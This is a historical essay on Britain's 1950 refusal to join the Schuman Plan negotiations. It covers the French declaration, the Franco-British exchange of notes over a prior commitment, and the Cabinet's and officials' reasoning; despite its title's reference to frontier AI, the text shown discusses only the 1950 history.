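# Britain's refusal to join the Schuman Plan, and what it suggests about pooled control of frontier AI

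## What France proposed and what Britain had at stake in May 1950

The Schuman Plan was a French proposal to run the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and any willing neighbour through a single authority, whose decisions would bind member governments. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister, announced it in Paris on 9 May 1950. West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg accepted, and with France they are known as the Six. In 1951 they signed the treaty that founded the European Coal and Steel Community, the first of the institutions that became the European Union. Britain, the largest producer of both coal and steel in Western Europe, stayed out of the talks. In 1954 it settled for an association agreement that gave it consultation without membership, and it did not join the European Communities until 1973.

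In May 1950 the British state owned the coal mines, but private shareholders still owned the steelworks. The usual explanation for Britain's refusal is that a Labour government would not hand two industries it had just nationalised to unelected officials. That explanation is wrong about at least the ownership of steel.

### The declaration of 9 May

The European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950* gives the full text of the French proposal. France proposed to place all French and German coal and steel production under a High Authority, within an organisation that other European countries could join. Coal and steel would immediately move between members free of customs duties and discriminatory freight rates. The High Authority would modernise production, supply coal and steel to every member on identical terms, develop exports in common, and equalise and improve workers' living conditions.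 Because the national industries started from very different positions, France also proposed a transition with a production and investment plan, payments to even out prices, and a fund to help firms reorganise.

The clauses on who would make decisions mattered more to Britain. Governments would appoint the members of the High Authority, with equal representation for each country, and would agree on a chairman. But the members would be independent, not bound by instructions from home, and their decisions would be enforceable in every member country. France promised some means of appeal but did not specify to whom. A representative of the United Nations would report publicly on the Authority's work twice a year.

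The French stated that the new body would "in no way prejudge the methods of ownership of enterprises". A government that had nationalised its mines could join and keep them. But a binding decision on prices or investment would apply to a public board just as it would to a private company.

Governments would negotiate the details, with a jointly chosen arbitrator to break deadlocks, and then sign a treaty that each parliament had to ratify. France also wanted participants to accept pooling and a binding authority as aims before the talks began.

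Schuman proposed this mainly to prevent war. Coal and steel were the raw materials of armaments, and he argued that once France and Germany produced them jointly, war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". He also called the plan a first step towards a European federation, which went well beyond what a coal and steel agreement needed.

### Monnet, Schuman and the Ruhr

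Jean Monnet, who ran the French national planning board, wrote the plan that carried Schuman's name. He had organised Allied shipping and supplies from London in the First World War and did similar work there at the start of the Second. Between the wars he worked for the League of Nations, which was paralysed by its member states' veto. Schuman came from Lorraine, on the German border, and had spent part of the Second World War under German surveillance.

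*Un changement d'espérance* (Rieben, Nathusius and colleagues, 2000), a documentary history of the declaration, recounts that Schuman's American and British colleagues asked him in September 1949 to think about the future of Germany. They were due to meet him in London on 10 May 1950, which gave him a deadline. Monnet and four helpers produced nine drafts between 17 April and 6 May, and the preparatory papers were burned on the evening of 8 May. By then Schuman had written to Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, and had his agreement. The French Cabinet approved the text on the morning of 9 May. The discussion was very short, according to *Telegram from Dean Acheson to James E. Webb on the Schuman Plan* (Acheson, 1950), in which the American secretary of state relayed reports from his embassy in Paris.

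Acheson knew of the plan in advance, but the British did not. According to Hansard (1950), the official record of Parliament, the text reached the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, on the afternoon of 9 May, and he had no earlier information. *The Schuman Plan and Franco-British relations*, an essay from CVCE, a documentation centre on European integration, reports that even the French ambassador in London had not known. Monnet's notes to Schuman suggest one reason. He wrote on 1 May that Britain would do nothing that might loosen its ties with the Dominions, or commit it to Europe further than the United States had committed itself. He had concluded that only France could make the first move.

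Monnet wanted to solve the problem of the Ruhr, the West German region whose coal and steel had armed Germany in two world wars. Clement Davies, the Liberal leader, told the Commons in June that the coal and ore of the Ruhr, the Saar and Alsace-Lorraine had been the main cause of quarrels between France and Germany for over 80 years (Hansard). The Cabinet Office's *Franco-German Steel and Coal Authority* (1950), a paper that the Treasury and other departments wrote for British ministers two days after the declaration, lists the ways France tried to keep hold of the region after 1945. The French first hoped to detach the Ruhr from Germany, and then to put its industries under international ownership. In December 1948 they got an International Authority for the Ruhr, which divided the region's coal between German users and export and had few other powers.

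France's other protection was a ceiling on German steel. The occupying powers limited West Germany to 11.1 million tons a year, after several increases that France had reluctantly accepted. West German plants could make more than that. *Britain and the Franco German Steel and Coal Pool* (1950), a background note for the press from the British Embassy in The Hague, put their capacity at 13.8 million tons, while the Cabinet Office's figure was nearly 16 million. According to Hansard (1951), West German works made 12.1 million tons in 1950, more than the limit in force that May.

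Monnet's note of 3 May to Schuman starts from Germany's request to produce 14 million tons of steel. He expected that France would refuse, the Americans would insist, and France would give way. German firms, whose prices the French could not match, would then dump steel on export markets. French industry would demand protection, the pre-war cartels (private agreements to fix prices and share out markets) would return, and Germany would look east for customers and in time for political partners. Monnet proposed that France stop relying on a production ceiling it could not hold. If both industries bought coal on the same terms and worked under the same rules, German growth would be much less threatening.

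British officials were more sceptical of French motives. The Cabinet Office paper argued that France had long justified its controls on the Ruhr on security grounds while worrying more and more about competition. Officials guessed that France hoped to freeze German output at about its current level, gain a say over the price of German coal, and shift steelmaking towards the iron ore of Lorraine. They were right about the commercial fear, which Monnet's notes set out at length alongside the fear of war. Monnet also admitted to the Americans that Lorraine steel would tend to become predominant. The guess about a freeze fits the evidence less well. Acheson's summary of the 3 May note includes the judgement that limiting steel production was no answer, and Monnet's group expected the plan to hurt French industry too, perhaps by closing a fifth of French coal capacity.

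### Supranational and intergovernmental

The word "intergovernmental" recurs in what the British wrote about the plan. In an intergovernmental body, governments decide together, and each keeps a veto or the right not to take part. One example was the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which Western European states had set up in 1948 to manage American Marshall aid. Its committees examined and compared national steel plans. If they had advised Britain to build fewer furnaces, the British government could have refused, and the matter would have ended there.

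The declaration proposed a supranational High Authority, which would be able to bind member states without their consent to each decision. A state would consent once, when its parliament ratified the treaty. If the Authority then set a common rule for steel prices, a British government inside the scheme would have to apply the rule even if it had argued against it.

Monnet wanted the second kind because he thought the first kind had failed. He told Schuman that two years of talks in the OEEC and the Council of Europe had brought no real progress. In The Banker's *British Industry and the Schuman Plan* (1950), an anonymous correspondent on the steel industry agreed that the OEEC had tried to guide steel investment "with singularly little success". But the correspondent did not blame the institution, because nobody could forecast demand well enough to set a target for a whole continent. A High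 Authority would face the same difficulty.

Anthony Eden, who opened the Commons debate of 26 June for the Conservative opposition, called the new term "supranational" a hideous phrase and pointed out that it did not appear in the French communiqué. He was content to describe the OEEC as intergovernmental.

### Coal and steel in figures

In the same debate, Stafford Cripps, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons that Britain produced about half of Western Europe's coal and about a third of its steel, more than any other single country. Large figures helped him defend the refusal, but the tonnages that British officials had collected in May support his figures.

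| | Steel (million tons a year) | Coal, 1949 (million tons) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 15.6 (1949) | 215 |
| West Germany | 11.1 (legal ceiling) | about 105 |
| France | 9.1 (1949) | 53 |
| Belgium, Netherlands and Luxembourg | about 6 | – |

Most of the table comes from the Embassy note, and the last steel figure comes from the Cabinet Office paper. Britain had 37 per cent of the steel, West Germany 27, France 22 and the three small countries 14. Italy, the remaining member of the Six, had a smaller industry, and including it would reduce each share slightly. CVCE also gives 37 per cent as Britain's share of output among the main producing countries in 1949. Cripps's figure of a third is lower because he counted all of Western Europe. The Six together produced far more steel than Britain, but Britain produced more coal than France and West Germany combined. The Netherlands produced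 only 1/40 of Western Europe's coal and 1/150 of its steel, by Cripps's reckoning.

Britain sold little of its steel to the countries that were about to pool theirs. Of the 2.5 million tons it exported directly in 1949, three quarters went outside Europe, and half of the total went to the Commonwealth. That left some 600,000 tons for all European customers, including those outside the Six, or about 4 per cent of British production. A further 3.1 million tons went abroad inside manufactured goods, which the Embassy note does not break down by destination. Britain also had no reason to worry about price in the short run. Its steel was cheaper than Belgian or French steel, and cheaper than German steel except for rolled bars. The embassy's press office had an interest in making this claim, but the officials in London also judged in their confidential paper that British costs compared favourably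 with those of competitors.

Coal tied Britain more closely to the continent. Britain had committed to export more than 20 million tons in 1950, and the Cabinet Office expected France to replace some British coal with German coal if the two countries' industries drew together. British steelmakers also needed scrap from Germany and got about a tenth of their iron ore from French North Africa.

A report for the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe had forecast that by 1953 Western Europe would have 8 million tons more steel capacity than it could use, equal to half of Britain's output. The Banker's correspondent thought the forecast was probably too gloomy, but reported that British steelmakers took the danger seriously. They remembered the 1920s, when foreign price-cutting had brought their industry close to collapse, and the 1930s, when the threat of British tariffs had won them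 a working agreement with the continental cartel. They wanted an international organisation to keep prices and output steady, but they did not think a supranational authority was the way to get one, and they were wary of giving up the tariffs and government support that had helped them before.

### Public mines and private steelworks

Clement Attlee's Labour government, which had to answer France, had been in power since 1945 and was re-elected in February 1950 with an overall majority of only five seats. Bevin, Attlee's foreign secretary, was a former trade-union leader who had done much to build the Atlantic alliance. By the summer of 1950 he was too ill to attend the Commons debate on the plan. Cripps ran economic policy. Herbert Morrison, Attlee's deputy and Lord President of the Council, had managed nationalisation, the transfer of industries from private to state ownership.

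Coal was among the first industries in that programme, and the mines passed to a public corporation, the National Coal Board, on 1 January 1947. Deschamps writes in *Reactions in the United Kingdom* that Labour had nationalised them to secure full employment and feared that foreign competition would now force unprofitable pits to close. A closure could deprive a mining district of its main employer, which was a concrete worry for a party with such a narrow majority.

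In May 1950 the steel companies still had their private owners and boards. Parliament had passed the Iron and Steel Act in November 1949, but the Act left the transfer to state ownership for later. The state corporation that was to take them over was not set up until October 1950, the same month that George Strauss, the minister of supply, sent the companies an order postponing the transfer, as Hansard (1950) shows. The shares of about eighty companies, among them Dorman Long, Colvilles and the United Steel Companies, passed to the corporation on 15 February 1951, according to Strauss's statement in Hansard (1951). By then the Six had been negotiating in Paris for almost eight months.

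## The exchange of notes, 9 May to 3 June 1950

In May 1950, Britain and France disagreed over what a government had to declare before it could negotiate. France asked every participant to announce in advance that it aimed to pool coal and steel under an authority whose decisions would be binding. Britain wanted to help work out the scheme and then decide whether to join. Between 25 May and 3 June, the two governments tried and failed to agree on a wording.

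Attlee's government published the notes in June, with French consent, as a 15-page White Paper. CVCE's *Memorandum from the French Government to the British Government (25 May 1950)* (2013) reproduces the French invitation from it. The ambassadors' telegrams and the Cabinet minutes, then secret, cover what the two sides told each other in private.

### Welcome in London, agreement in Bonn

Attlee first spoke about the plan in the Commons on 11 May. In his statement, quoted in *Broker or Brakeman?* (Uz Hançarlı 2018), a study of the parliamentary debates, he welcomed the French initiative "to end the age-long feud with Germany" and promised to approach it in a sympathetic spirit, but said its economic consequences needed very careful study. Eden asked whether countries other than France and Germany could take part. According to Hansard, Attlee replied, "So I understand", which suggests he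 knew little about the plan beyond the French text. Bevin was less friendly to the plan in private. CVCE reports that he complained at once to close colleagues, and suggests he resented learning of it after Adenauer and Acheson had.

Schuman and Monnet were in London that week, Schuman for talks on the occupation of Germany, and they used the visit to explain the plan to ministers and officials. The French and British accounts of those conversations differ slightly. According to the French note of 25 May, the visitors explained that governments had to agree on the principles first and would then study the many practical problems together to reach a treaty. Attlee gave the British version on 13 June, in a statement recorded in Hansard. He said the French had not worked out how their proposal would apply in practice but had definite views on procedure. Governments would accept the principles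 at the outset, and the next step would be a treaty embodying them. His account included no joint study of the practical problems before the treaty.

Monnet then went to Bonn with Bernard Clappier, the head of Schuman's private office. Sir Oliver Harvey, the British ambassador in Paris, met Clappier at a social occasion on 24 May and learned that Adenauer had accepted "the French text". Harvey took this to be the declaration of 9 May. As he explained in a despatch of 6 June, *Note from Oliver Harvey on the United Kingdom's absence from the negotiations* (published 2012), Clappier meant a draft joint communiqué, which the French had not yet shown to London.

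The draft reached the British the next day, with the French invitation. In it, the governments would announce that they were "resolved to carry out a common action" by pooling their coal and steel and creating an authority whose decisions would bind them. They would then negotiate on the basis of the "principles and essential undertakings" in the May declaration. The French note added that Adenauer had agreed, that the Belgian, Dutch, Luxembourg and Italian governments had the text, and that France planned to publish it towards the middle of the following week. France hoped Britain would take part "on the same conditions".

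A message from Bevin to Schuman crossed with this note, so each government had put its position in writing before reading the other's. Bevin suggested that France and Germany open direct talks with some British participation, and did not mention a prior commitment. By then France also had an agreement with Bonn, so any softening of the text for Britain risked reopening a matter that Adenauer had settled. Attlee acknowledged to the Commons in June that the German acceptance had "naturally determined" the course of the exchange.

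### One French word and its translations

On 27 May the British replied that they could not join talks if they first had to accept the pool and an authority with sovereign powers. *Steel and Coal Merger* (1950), in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reports a French spokesman's response that weekend. He said France was not asking anyone to sign up to an agreement in advance, but those who joined the talks had to accept the principle of an authority that could override their governments.

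Schuman called Harvey in on the evening of 30 May and gave him a longer answer, which appears in translation as CVCE's *Memorandum by the French government to the British government* (2013). The French denied demanding a commitment to pool resources as a condition of entry. They wrote that only a treaty signed by a government and ratified by its parliament would commit it. They wanted prior agreement on objectives because they expected serious practical difficulties, which negotiators could overcome quickly only if they were guided by common principles.

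Harvey described the conversation in a telegram, *Message from Oliver Harvey to Kenneth Younger on the Schuman Plan question* (published 2012). Schuman had only just read the memorandum. He thought the two governments had misunderstood each other over the French word "engagement" and the English word "commitment". The documents partly support this. In the French original, CVCE's *Mémorandum du gouvernement français au gouvernement britannique sur le plan Schuman*, "engagement" occurs in three successive paragraphs. The English translator used "undertaking" for what Britain feared and "commitment" for what France denied wanting, then left the word in French in the sentence that explained it. There the French defined it mildly, as agreement on the fundamental objectives.

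But that explanation covered only the second paragraph of the draft communiqué, which set out the basis for negotiations. Harvey objected to the announcement in the first paragraph. He told Schuman that his government could not state that it had decided to put British resources into the pool when it did not yet know whether it would join. He called this "a question of honesty and of not encouraging false hopes". Schuman asked whether the British at least hoped to join eventually. Harvey answered that they had a completely open mind.

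The French also tried to calm British fears about the authority. It would act within a mandate, governments could appeal against it, and a treaty would define its powers precisely. Its task would rule out any harm to full employment in countries that had achieved it. But it had to be independent of governments, and the French described this "partial fusion of sovereignty" as their contribution to Europe's problems. Although they had softened the word "engagement", they still proposed an authority with binding powers.

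Still, the promise that nothing would bind before ratification did little to reassure the British, even though they could have negotiated and then refused to sign. One reason appears in the cabinet minutes of 2 June, CVCE's *Conclusions of a meeting of the Cabinet on the refusal to participate* (2012). Ministers understood that France wanted governments to sign and ratify a treaty of general principles before anyone examined a practical scheme. Parliament would then create the High Authority before finding out what it meant for the coalfields, so the right to refuse ratification would come too early to be of much use.

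The memorandum of 30 May does not fit that reading well, because it promised that the treaty would settle the Authority's powers and the means of appeal. The treaty could not settle prices or investment, which the Authority would decide once it existed, so some uncertainty would have remained however long the governments talked. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1950), which called the deadlock "unfortunate and faintly ridiculous", also pointed out that France could not supply all the details in advance, because they would depend partly on what Britain wanted.

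The British also had a political objection. A government that had publicly adopted an aim would be legally free to abandon it, but its new partners would see it do so. In their closing communiqué, the British wrote of the "unhappy situation" that would arise if the discussions compelled them to withdraw. They expected staying out from the start to do less damage than leaving partway through.

### From "resolved" to "immediate aim"

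Schuman ended the meeting of 30 May by inviting the Foreign Office to draft a paragraph on Britain's position for the communiqué. He wanted it to give some sign that Britain wished to come in eventually. The next day London sent a text in which Britain said it would join the conversations in the hope that they would produce a scheme it could enter, but could not yet make "any more precise commitment".

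According to CVCE, Monnet told the French government that giving Britain a special status from the start would directly threaten the supranational character of the pool. He thought the talks could succeed only among countries that had shown from the outset that they agreed on the aims. The French rejected the British paragraph and on 1 June offered a change to their own text instead.

| Text | Position on the pool and the authority |
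| --- | --- |
| French draft, 25 May | Governments "are resolved to carry out a common action" by pooling and by creating a binding authority |
| British paragraph, 31 May | Britain takes part "in a constructive spirit and in full sympathy with the aims" of the proposal, hoping for a scheme it can join |
| French revision, 1 June | Governments "set to themselves as an immediate aim" the pool and the binding authority |
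| British communiqué, 3 June | Britain will neither "accept in advance" nor "reject in advance" the principles |

The French had made a real concession by changing "resolved" to "immediate aim". The new wording made pooling a goal that governments might not reach, rather than a decision they had already taken. The Six published this version, so every founding member entered the talks on the softer text.

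The British paragraph was also warmer than the refusal that followed it, but it left out the binding authority. Britain would have expressed sympathy with the aims of the French proposal and hoped for "a scheme", which could have been a committee of ministers with a veto. A British delegate could then have opened the talks by arguing that the authority's decisions should not bind. He would have had difficulty arguing that under the French text, though he could still have argued about votes, appeals and the limits of the authority's powers. The British communiqué's description of "a substantial difference of approach" over the basis for opening the talks was fair. The French had written on 30 May that the two governments could not differ over objectives, but Monnet's objection to a special status for Britain suggests that he saw the difference too.

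The historian Christopher Lord, whose view Uz Hançarlı reports, similarly argues that France did not require participants to accept supranationalism in advance, but refused to let the conference discuss any other mechanism. This describes the condition's likely effect well but understates what the French asked governments to sign, since both drafts described the binding authority as something the signatories themselves wanted.

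### Eight o'clock on 2 June

According to the Cabinet minutes, the French would feel compelled to go ahead without Britain if it could not promise by 8 p.m. on 2 June to join the talks on the basis of the revised text. The note had reached Harvey in Paris only the night before, according to a Reuter report of 2 June (*Negotiations as to Europe’s Steel and Coal; Crisis Caused*, Papers Past). Bevin was in a London clinic waiting for an operation, and Parliament had risen for the Whitsun holiday.

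British ministers reckoned the deadline at 24 hours and called it an "ultimatum". They wanted Paris to know that they were surprised at such "summary treatment" in a matter of this importance. On 6 June Harvey, in milder language, criticised the French for moving too fast and creating an impression of pressure.

The French saw the time limit as a publication date that had already slipped. They had told London on 25 May that they would publish in the middle of the following week, which meant about 31 May. On the evening of 31 May, the American ambassador in Paris, David Bruce, reported that the declaration would probably come out on Friday, 2 June (*Telegram from David Bruce to Dean Acheson (Paris, 31 May 1950)*, published 2012). He also reported that some of the French feared delay because momentum was in their favour and they wanted to use it. The French had therefore given about a week's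 notice of the approximate date, but the wording they asked Britain to accept was one day old, so the complaint about haste was fair on that point.

American officials thought both sides were hurrying. *Schuman Plan* (1950), in the Otago Daily Times, reported the State Department's view that Schuman should feel free to explore his idea with the Germans or anyone else, and that nobody should ask Bevin to accept it in principle until the French had worked it out in more detail. Bevin had proposed something close to this on 25 May.

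The Cabinet rejected the French text that afternoon and proposed that ministers from the countries concerned meet to settle how to examine the plan. Harvey took the proposal to Schuman late in the evening. Schuman seemed at first to welcome it, and Harvey left fairly optimistic. The matter does not seem to have ended simply because eight o'clock had passed.

By the next morning Schuman had changed his answer and told Harvey that his government could not agree to the meeting because it would delay the negotiations. He added in confidence that France also did not want to air its differences with Britain in front of a German delegation. The public explanation was that the notes had already made both positions clear and that a meeting offered no serious prospect of bringing them closer.

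Over the weekend, France published the six governments' joint communiqué and a second one promising to keep Britain informed and leaving room for it to join later. The Six presented the pool and the binding authority as their "immediate objective", in the translation printed by New Zealand's Gisborne Herald and archived on Papers Past. French spokesmen called it a "historic day for Europe".

The British communiqué (CVCE, *British communiqué on the Schuman Plan (3 June 1950)*, 2012) welcomed the French initiative and blamed the failure on the "prior commitment", which the government said it could not give because of its responsibility to Parliament and the people. According to the Gisborne Herald's report of the communiqué, Britain also offered to attend a ministers' meeting if France would consider a fresh approach. Britain added that it was working on its own proposals, inspired by the French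 plan, to make a constructive contribution. Ten days later Attlee told the Commons there was no question of putting forward an alternative, because it might look like an attempt to divert the Six.

### Whether France meant to keep Britain out

Harvey's despatch of 6 June contains an early version of the suspicion that France had set a condition it knew Britain would refuse. He had no doubt that French insistence on a published commitment was the immediate cause of the failure. He attributed this rigidity partly to national temperament, contrasting French logic with British step-by-step habits. There is more evidence for his other explanations.

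The French were astonished and pleased at having committed the Germans to a text, he thought, and would do nothing that might let them back out. This reason had little to do with Britain, but an exception for the British would have given the Germans grounds to ask for one too. Schuman had told Harvey much the same on 30 May, arguing that Germany, Belgium, Luxembourg and Italy had committed themselves and that it would be most undesirable to go back on that.

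Harvey also thought the French feared that an uncommitted British delegation would blur the plan with counter-proposals, and that other delegations might follow its example. In his view, Monnet and Clappier had "excessively tidy minds" and suspected Britain of wanting something looser, like the OEEC. A Labour Party delegation had just strengthened that suspicion at a meeting of European socialists in Copenhagen. Harvey concluded that the French sincerely wanted Britain in, but that some of them would rather do without it than admit it uncommitted.

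Bruce had found the same division a week earlier. Some French politicians, many of them Socialists, wanted to treat Britain like a special partner in a firm, who would put in capital once the firm was making a profit, and were ready to compromise on the terms. Others believed that Britain would not give up any sovereignty in the near future, and that a special invitation would give it the chance "to obstruct and sabotage the plan's objectives". Bruce did not name the second group, but Monnet's objection to the British paragraph was very close to theirs.

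The evidence for deliberate exclusion is strongest in Monnet's case. By 1 May he had concluded that Britain would do nothing to loosen its Commonwealth ties. He took the communiqué to Bonn before London had seen it, and he opposed the one formula that would have let Britain in on its own terms. On the last day, Pierre Uri, an economic adviser at Monnet's planning board, drafted the statement in which the foreign ministry's spokesman was to turn down the ministers' meeting, according to the caption to Uri's *Projet de communiqué du Quai d'Orsay sur les négociations du plan Schuman*. Yet on 25 May Monnet also wrote at length to his friend Edwin Plowden, chairman of Britain's Economic Planning Board, about the role and powers of the future High Authority. He had little reason to do so if he only wanted Britain to stay away. His recorded objection was to Britain joining the talks on special terms.

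Schuman's behaviour fits the theory badly. He suggested the additional paragraph himself, and he seemed to welcome the ministers' meeting when Harvey first proposed it to him. Both times the French government then took a harder line, and Harvey attributed the ministry's stiffness largely to Clappier. Harvey judged on 30 May, and again on 6 June, that Schuman genuinely wanted Britain to take part. Jules Moch, a leading Socialist, told Harvey on 2 June that the party's hundred votes in the National Assembly would go against the government if it tried to proceed without Britain. A plan to exclude Britain would therefore have put the government's majority at considerable risk.

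Neither man had to see the exclusion as permanent. Uz Hançarlı recounts that when Schuman launched the plan, he told journalists that Britain might adapt to it once Britain saw that it worked. French officials repeated the prediction on the day of the communiqués. If they believed this, starting without Britain would have seemed a small sacrifice for keeping the authority intact.

Uz Hançarlı summarises two historians who blame London. Edmund Dell, a former Labour minister, called the refusal a failure that affected the whole of Britain's post-war history. Anne Deighton attributes the loss of initiative in Europe to both main parties' disdain for the continent and fear for sovereignty. These judgements make sense only if Britain had a real invitation to refuse. CVCE puts more weight on French calculation. In its account, Monnet and Schuman sensed that the British would have reservations,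 kept them in the dark, and did not intend to let them impede the talks. But it also says the French government was still trying to persuade Britain on 30 May.

These accounts are compatible if the condition was meant to keep out an uncommitted Britain. The French let the Netherlands in with a reservation, but the Dutch had accepted the text first. Eden argued in the Commons on 26 June that the government had read the condition too literally. He pointed out that Schuman had since told the delegates in Paris that they would pool their ideas, "confront them and choose between them" (Hansard). A British delegation that had signed the communiqué would probably have found more room to argue than the Cabinet expected.

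Monnet had good reason to worry about how the British would use that room. In August Harold Macmillan and David Eccles, two Conservatives whose party had urged the government to join the talks, put a counter-proposal to the assembly of the Council of Europe. According to CVCE, their plan would have given the High Authority's powers to a committee of ministers and, for the first five years, let any country veto decisions it thought harmful to its basic economic, social or strategic policy.

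## Why ministers and officials said no

The Cabinet met at half past two on Friday 2 June, five and a half hours before the French deadline. Morrison chaired because Attlee, Bevin and Cripps were away. Bevin was in hospital, and the Whitsun recess probably explains the other two absences, though the minutes reproduced by CVCE give no reason for them. Seven other Cabinet ministers attended, including Emanuel Shinwell (defence), George Isaacs (labour) and Patrick Gordon Walker (Commonwealth relations). Strauss, who was responsible for steel, and the minister of fuel and power did not attend. Kenneth Younger, Bevin's deputy at the Foreign Office, opened the discussion.

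The absences probably made little difference. Morrison and Younger had gone to see Bevin that morning, and their conversation appears in CVCE's *Record of a conversation with Ernest Bevin on the Schuman Plan* (1950). They conceded that the new French wording would not bind Britain in law. But they thought the word "aim" conveyed the scheme's basic idea, a European organisation through which its members could control German industry. They thought Britain should say so at once if it did not accept that idea.

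Bevin agreed to reject the text. He thought a commission should first have advised governments on whether such a scheme was desirable, and that giving in to one ultimatum would invite another. Yet he wanted the French plan to succeed and the government to do everything in its power to help it. The Cabinet sent Paris the reply he proposed.

At a meeting of senior ministers on 10 May, Cripps agreed with Morrison that the plan's political implications were its most alarming feature, according to CVCE's *Record of a meeting at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (1950). In the Commons debate of 26 June, as Uz Hançarlı recounts, Cripps proposed the amendment that defended the refusal. Attlee also defended the refusal. Neither man seems likely to have argued for the French text.

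### The reasons in the minutes

Officials from the departments concerned had also met that morning. A report by the Committee of Officials (1950), signed by Sir Edward Bridges of the Treasury, advised ministers to reject the French text. The report was evidently Cabinet paper C.P. (50) 120, because Sir Norman Brook, the Cabinet secretary, repeated some of its phrases in his minutes.

The officials saw no basic difference between the two French drafts, since both asked Britain for a promise before any negotiation. They did not rule out "some measures of pooling or some surrender of sovereignty", but they thought it wrong to promise either without knowing more precisely what it involved.

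The Cabinet agreed. Brook recorded a general view that no British government could accept such a commitment without a chance to assess the consequences for "our key industries, our export trade and our level of employment". This is the only reason he recorded as the view of the whole meeting. He listed the others as points made in discussion, without names, so it is impossible to tell how many ministers shared each one.

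Ministers also considered how the refusal would look. They expected most of the press and Parliament to support them, apart from groups that would favour almost any scheme for European integration. They worried more that Americans would see another sign of British reluctance to promote European union, so they wanted to publish their reasons quickly. The Otago Daily Times had reported that State Department officials shared part of Bevin's objection, so ministers had less to fear from the department than they supposed.

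Ministers also discussed slowing the French down by arguing that the Germans could not negotiate without permission from the occupying powers, which included Britain. They thought it was too late for that, because Attlee had welcomed Franco-German talks in the Commons on 11 May. They kept the argument in reserve for when Germany came to sign a treaty.

Some ministers suspected a hidden political motive behind the French hurry. They wondered whether France hoped the plan would get it out of new defence commitments, which the North Atlantic Council had recently signalled, or was counting on American support. Nobody seems to have offered evidence for either guess.

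Brook listed the Commonwealth last. Ministers thought that Britain's ties with it set the country apart from the other Europeans, and that they should be slow to accept the French principle without consulting the other Commonwealth members, "especially as it appeared to involve some surrender of sovereignty". Sovereignty appears as an objection nowhere else in the minutes.

Officials had given the question much more weight. They told ministers that the economic arguments for joining and for staying out were "not conclusive one way or the other", and that the main issues were "really political". Schuman had presented his plan as a step towards a European federation. The British government's settled policy was to avoid any irrevocable political or economic commitment to Europe unless it could measure the extent and effects. The French were asking for such a commitment just as the Western allies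 had decided to strengthen the Atlantic community.

The two objections were closely linked, because officials saw a promise made before anyone knew the details as the plainest case of a commitment that Britain could not measure. But a government could overcome the first problem by learning the details, and might still dislike the commitment.

Ministers also chose which of these reasons to publish. The officials' draft announcement ended with a reference to the Atlantic Pact, which the Cabinet struck out. Ministers wanted instead to express regret at the French insistence on a prior commitment, "having regard to their obligations to Parliament and to the public". Three weeks earlier, *Memorandum by Sir I. Kirkpatrick on the political implications* (Kirkpatrick, 1950) had advised the Foreign Office that, if Britain refused, it would be more convenient to appeal to the Atlantic community than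 to proclaim a reluctance to get too involved in Europe. The Cabinet's wording mentioned neither. The objection to a prior commitment was sincere, since ministers gave it to each other in a secret meeting, but it was also the reason least likely to offend the Americans or the French.

### Nationalised industries and the Durham miners

Two objections became prominent later in June: that the High Authority would be unelected, and that Labour had nationalised the mines and was about to nationalise steel. Neither appears in Brook's minutes, the officials' report or the note of the conversation with Bevin. The closest is the phrase about obligations to Parliament and the public, by which ministers meant their duty not to promise something they could not yet explain.

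A secretary's summary can leave things out, so this omission would prove little by itself. It is more telling because officials had noticed the problem within two days of the declaration. The Cabinet Office's *Internal note from the British authorities on the economic implications* (1950), the 11 May Treasury paper for ministers that traced French policy on the Ruhr, listed "the position of nationalised industries" among the plan's constitutional difficulties. It then assumed that governments could "somehow" overcome these difficulties and went on to the economics. Three weeks later, officials left the problem out of their advice to refuse.

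CVCE's own history of the episode describes the main British objection differently, as opposition to a technocratic body with the power to intervene in Britain's economic policy. Several of the May papers support the point about intervention, but worry about technocrats is much harder to find in them. CVCE's description fits the public argument of late June better than the Cabinet's reasoning on 2 June.

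The evidence most often cited for a nationalisation motive is Morrison's remark that "the Durham miners won't wear it". Durham was a solidly Labour coalfield in north-east England. The remark comes from Bernard Donoughue and George Jones's biography of Morrison, published in 1973, more than twenty years after the decision and eight years after his death. It seems to rest on recollection, as it appears neither in Brook's minutes nor in the note of that morning's talk with Bevin. Morrison may well have said it, since a Cabinet secretary would hardly have minuted such a remark, but it is poor evidence for why the government as a whole refused.

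It is also unclear what he would have meant. Miners might have feared that foreign competition would close their pits, the danger that Deschamps describes. But the Cabinet Office paper argued that British coal would hold its domestic market even after prices were equalised, because it could compete with continental coal. It also said that the National Union of Mineworkers would probably support raising the lowest wages to the level of the highest, at least in theory, and that organised labour in general was likely to favour the plan.

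The officials foresaw practical trouble over wages. British employers and unions settled pay between themselves, without the government, and the High Authority might interfere with that. It might also divert to workers in another country money that could have raised British wages, and the officials seriously doubted that British unions would accept this.

CVCE's *The United Kingdom’s absence from the negotiations on the ECSC Treaty* lists one union reaction, a letter of 26 June in which the Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions welcomed the refusal. The Confederation's members used steel and did not mine coal, and it wrote more than three weeks after the Cabinet had decided. On this evidence, Morrison's remark, if he made it, was a guess about his own voters. The remark fits the Cabinet's general worry about employment and has nothing to do with who owned the pits.

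### What officials had advised in May

Ministers had misgivings about the plan before France set any condition. On 10 May Attlee, Morrison, Bevin, Cripps and Shinwell agreed that the French had behaved "extremely badly" in announcing it without consulting London or Washington. The *Record of conversations between Mr. Bevin, Mr. Acheson and Mr. Schuman* (1950) shows that Bevin complained to Schuman and Acheson in person the next day. He told them he had been embarrassed because the Commons had naturally assumed that he knew all about the plan.

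Injured pride only partly explained the ministers' reaction. Cripps thought the plan looked like a challenge to Britain and the United States. He also feared that Russia might get a foothold in the control of European steel, because the invitation was open to Eastern Europe. The ministers as a group regretted a drift away from the Atlantic community and towards European federation. They settled on "a very cautious and non-committal attitude" until departments had studied the proposal's economic, strategic and diplomatic sides.

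A committee drawn from several departments took on that work and, CVCE reports, cooperated with employers and trade unions. The first papers were ready for a meeting on the evening of 11 May. The National Coal Board gave its first impressions on 17 May, according to CVCE's *The British position on the Schuman proposal*.

#### The economic estimates

The Treasury and its partners considered three cases: a pool of France and Germany alone, a pool that included other Western European countries but not Britain, and a pool that Britain joined. They expected little short-term harm to British steel in any of them. The industry had low costs and fairly stable markets in the Commonwealth, and it made types of steel that were still scarce.

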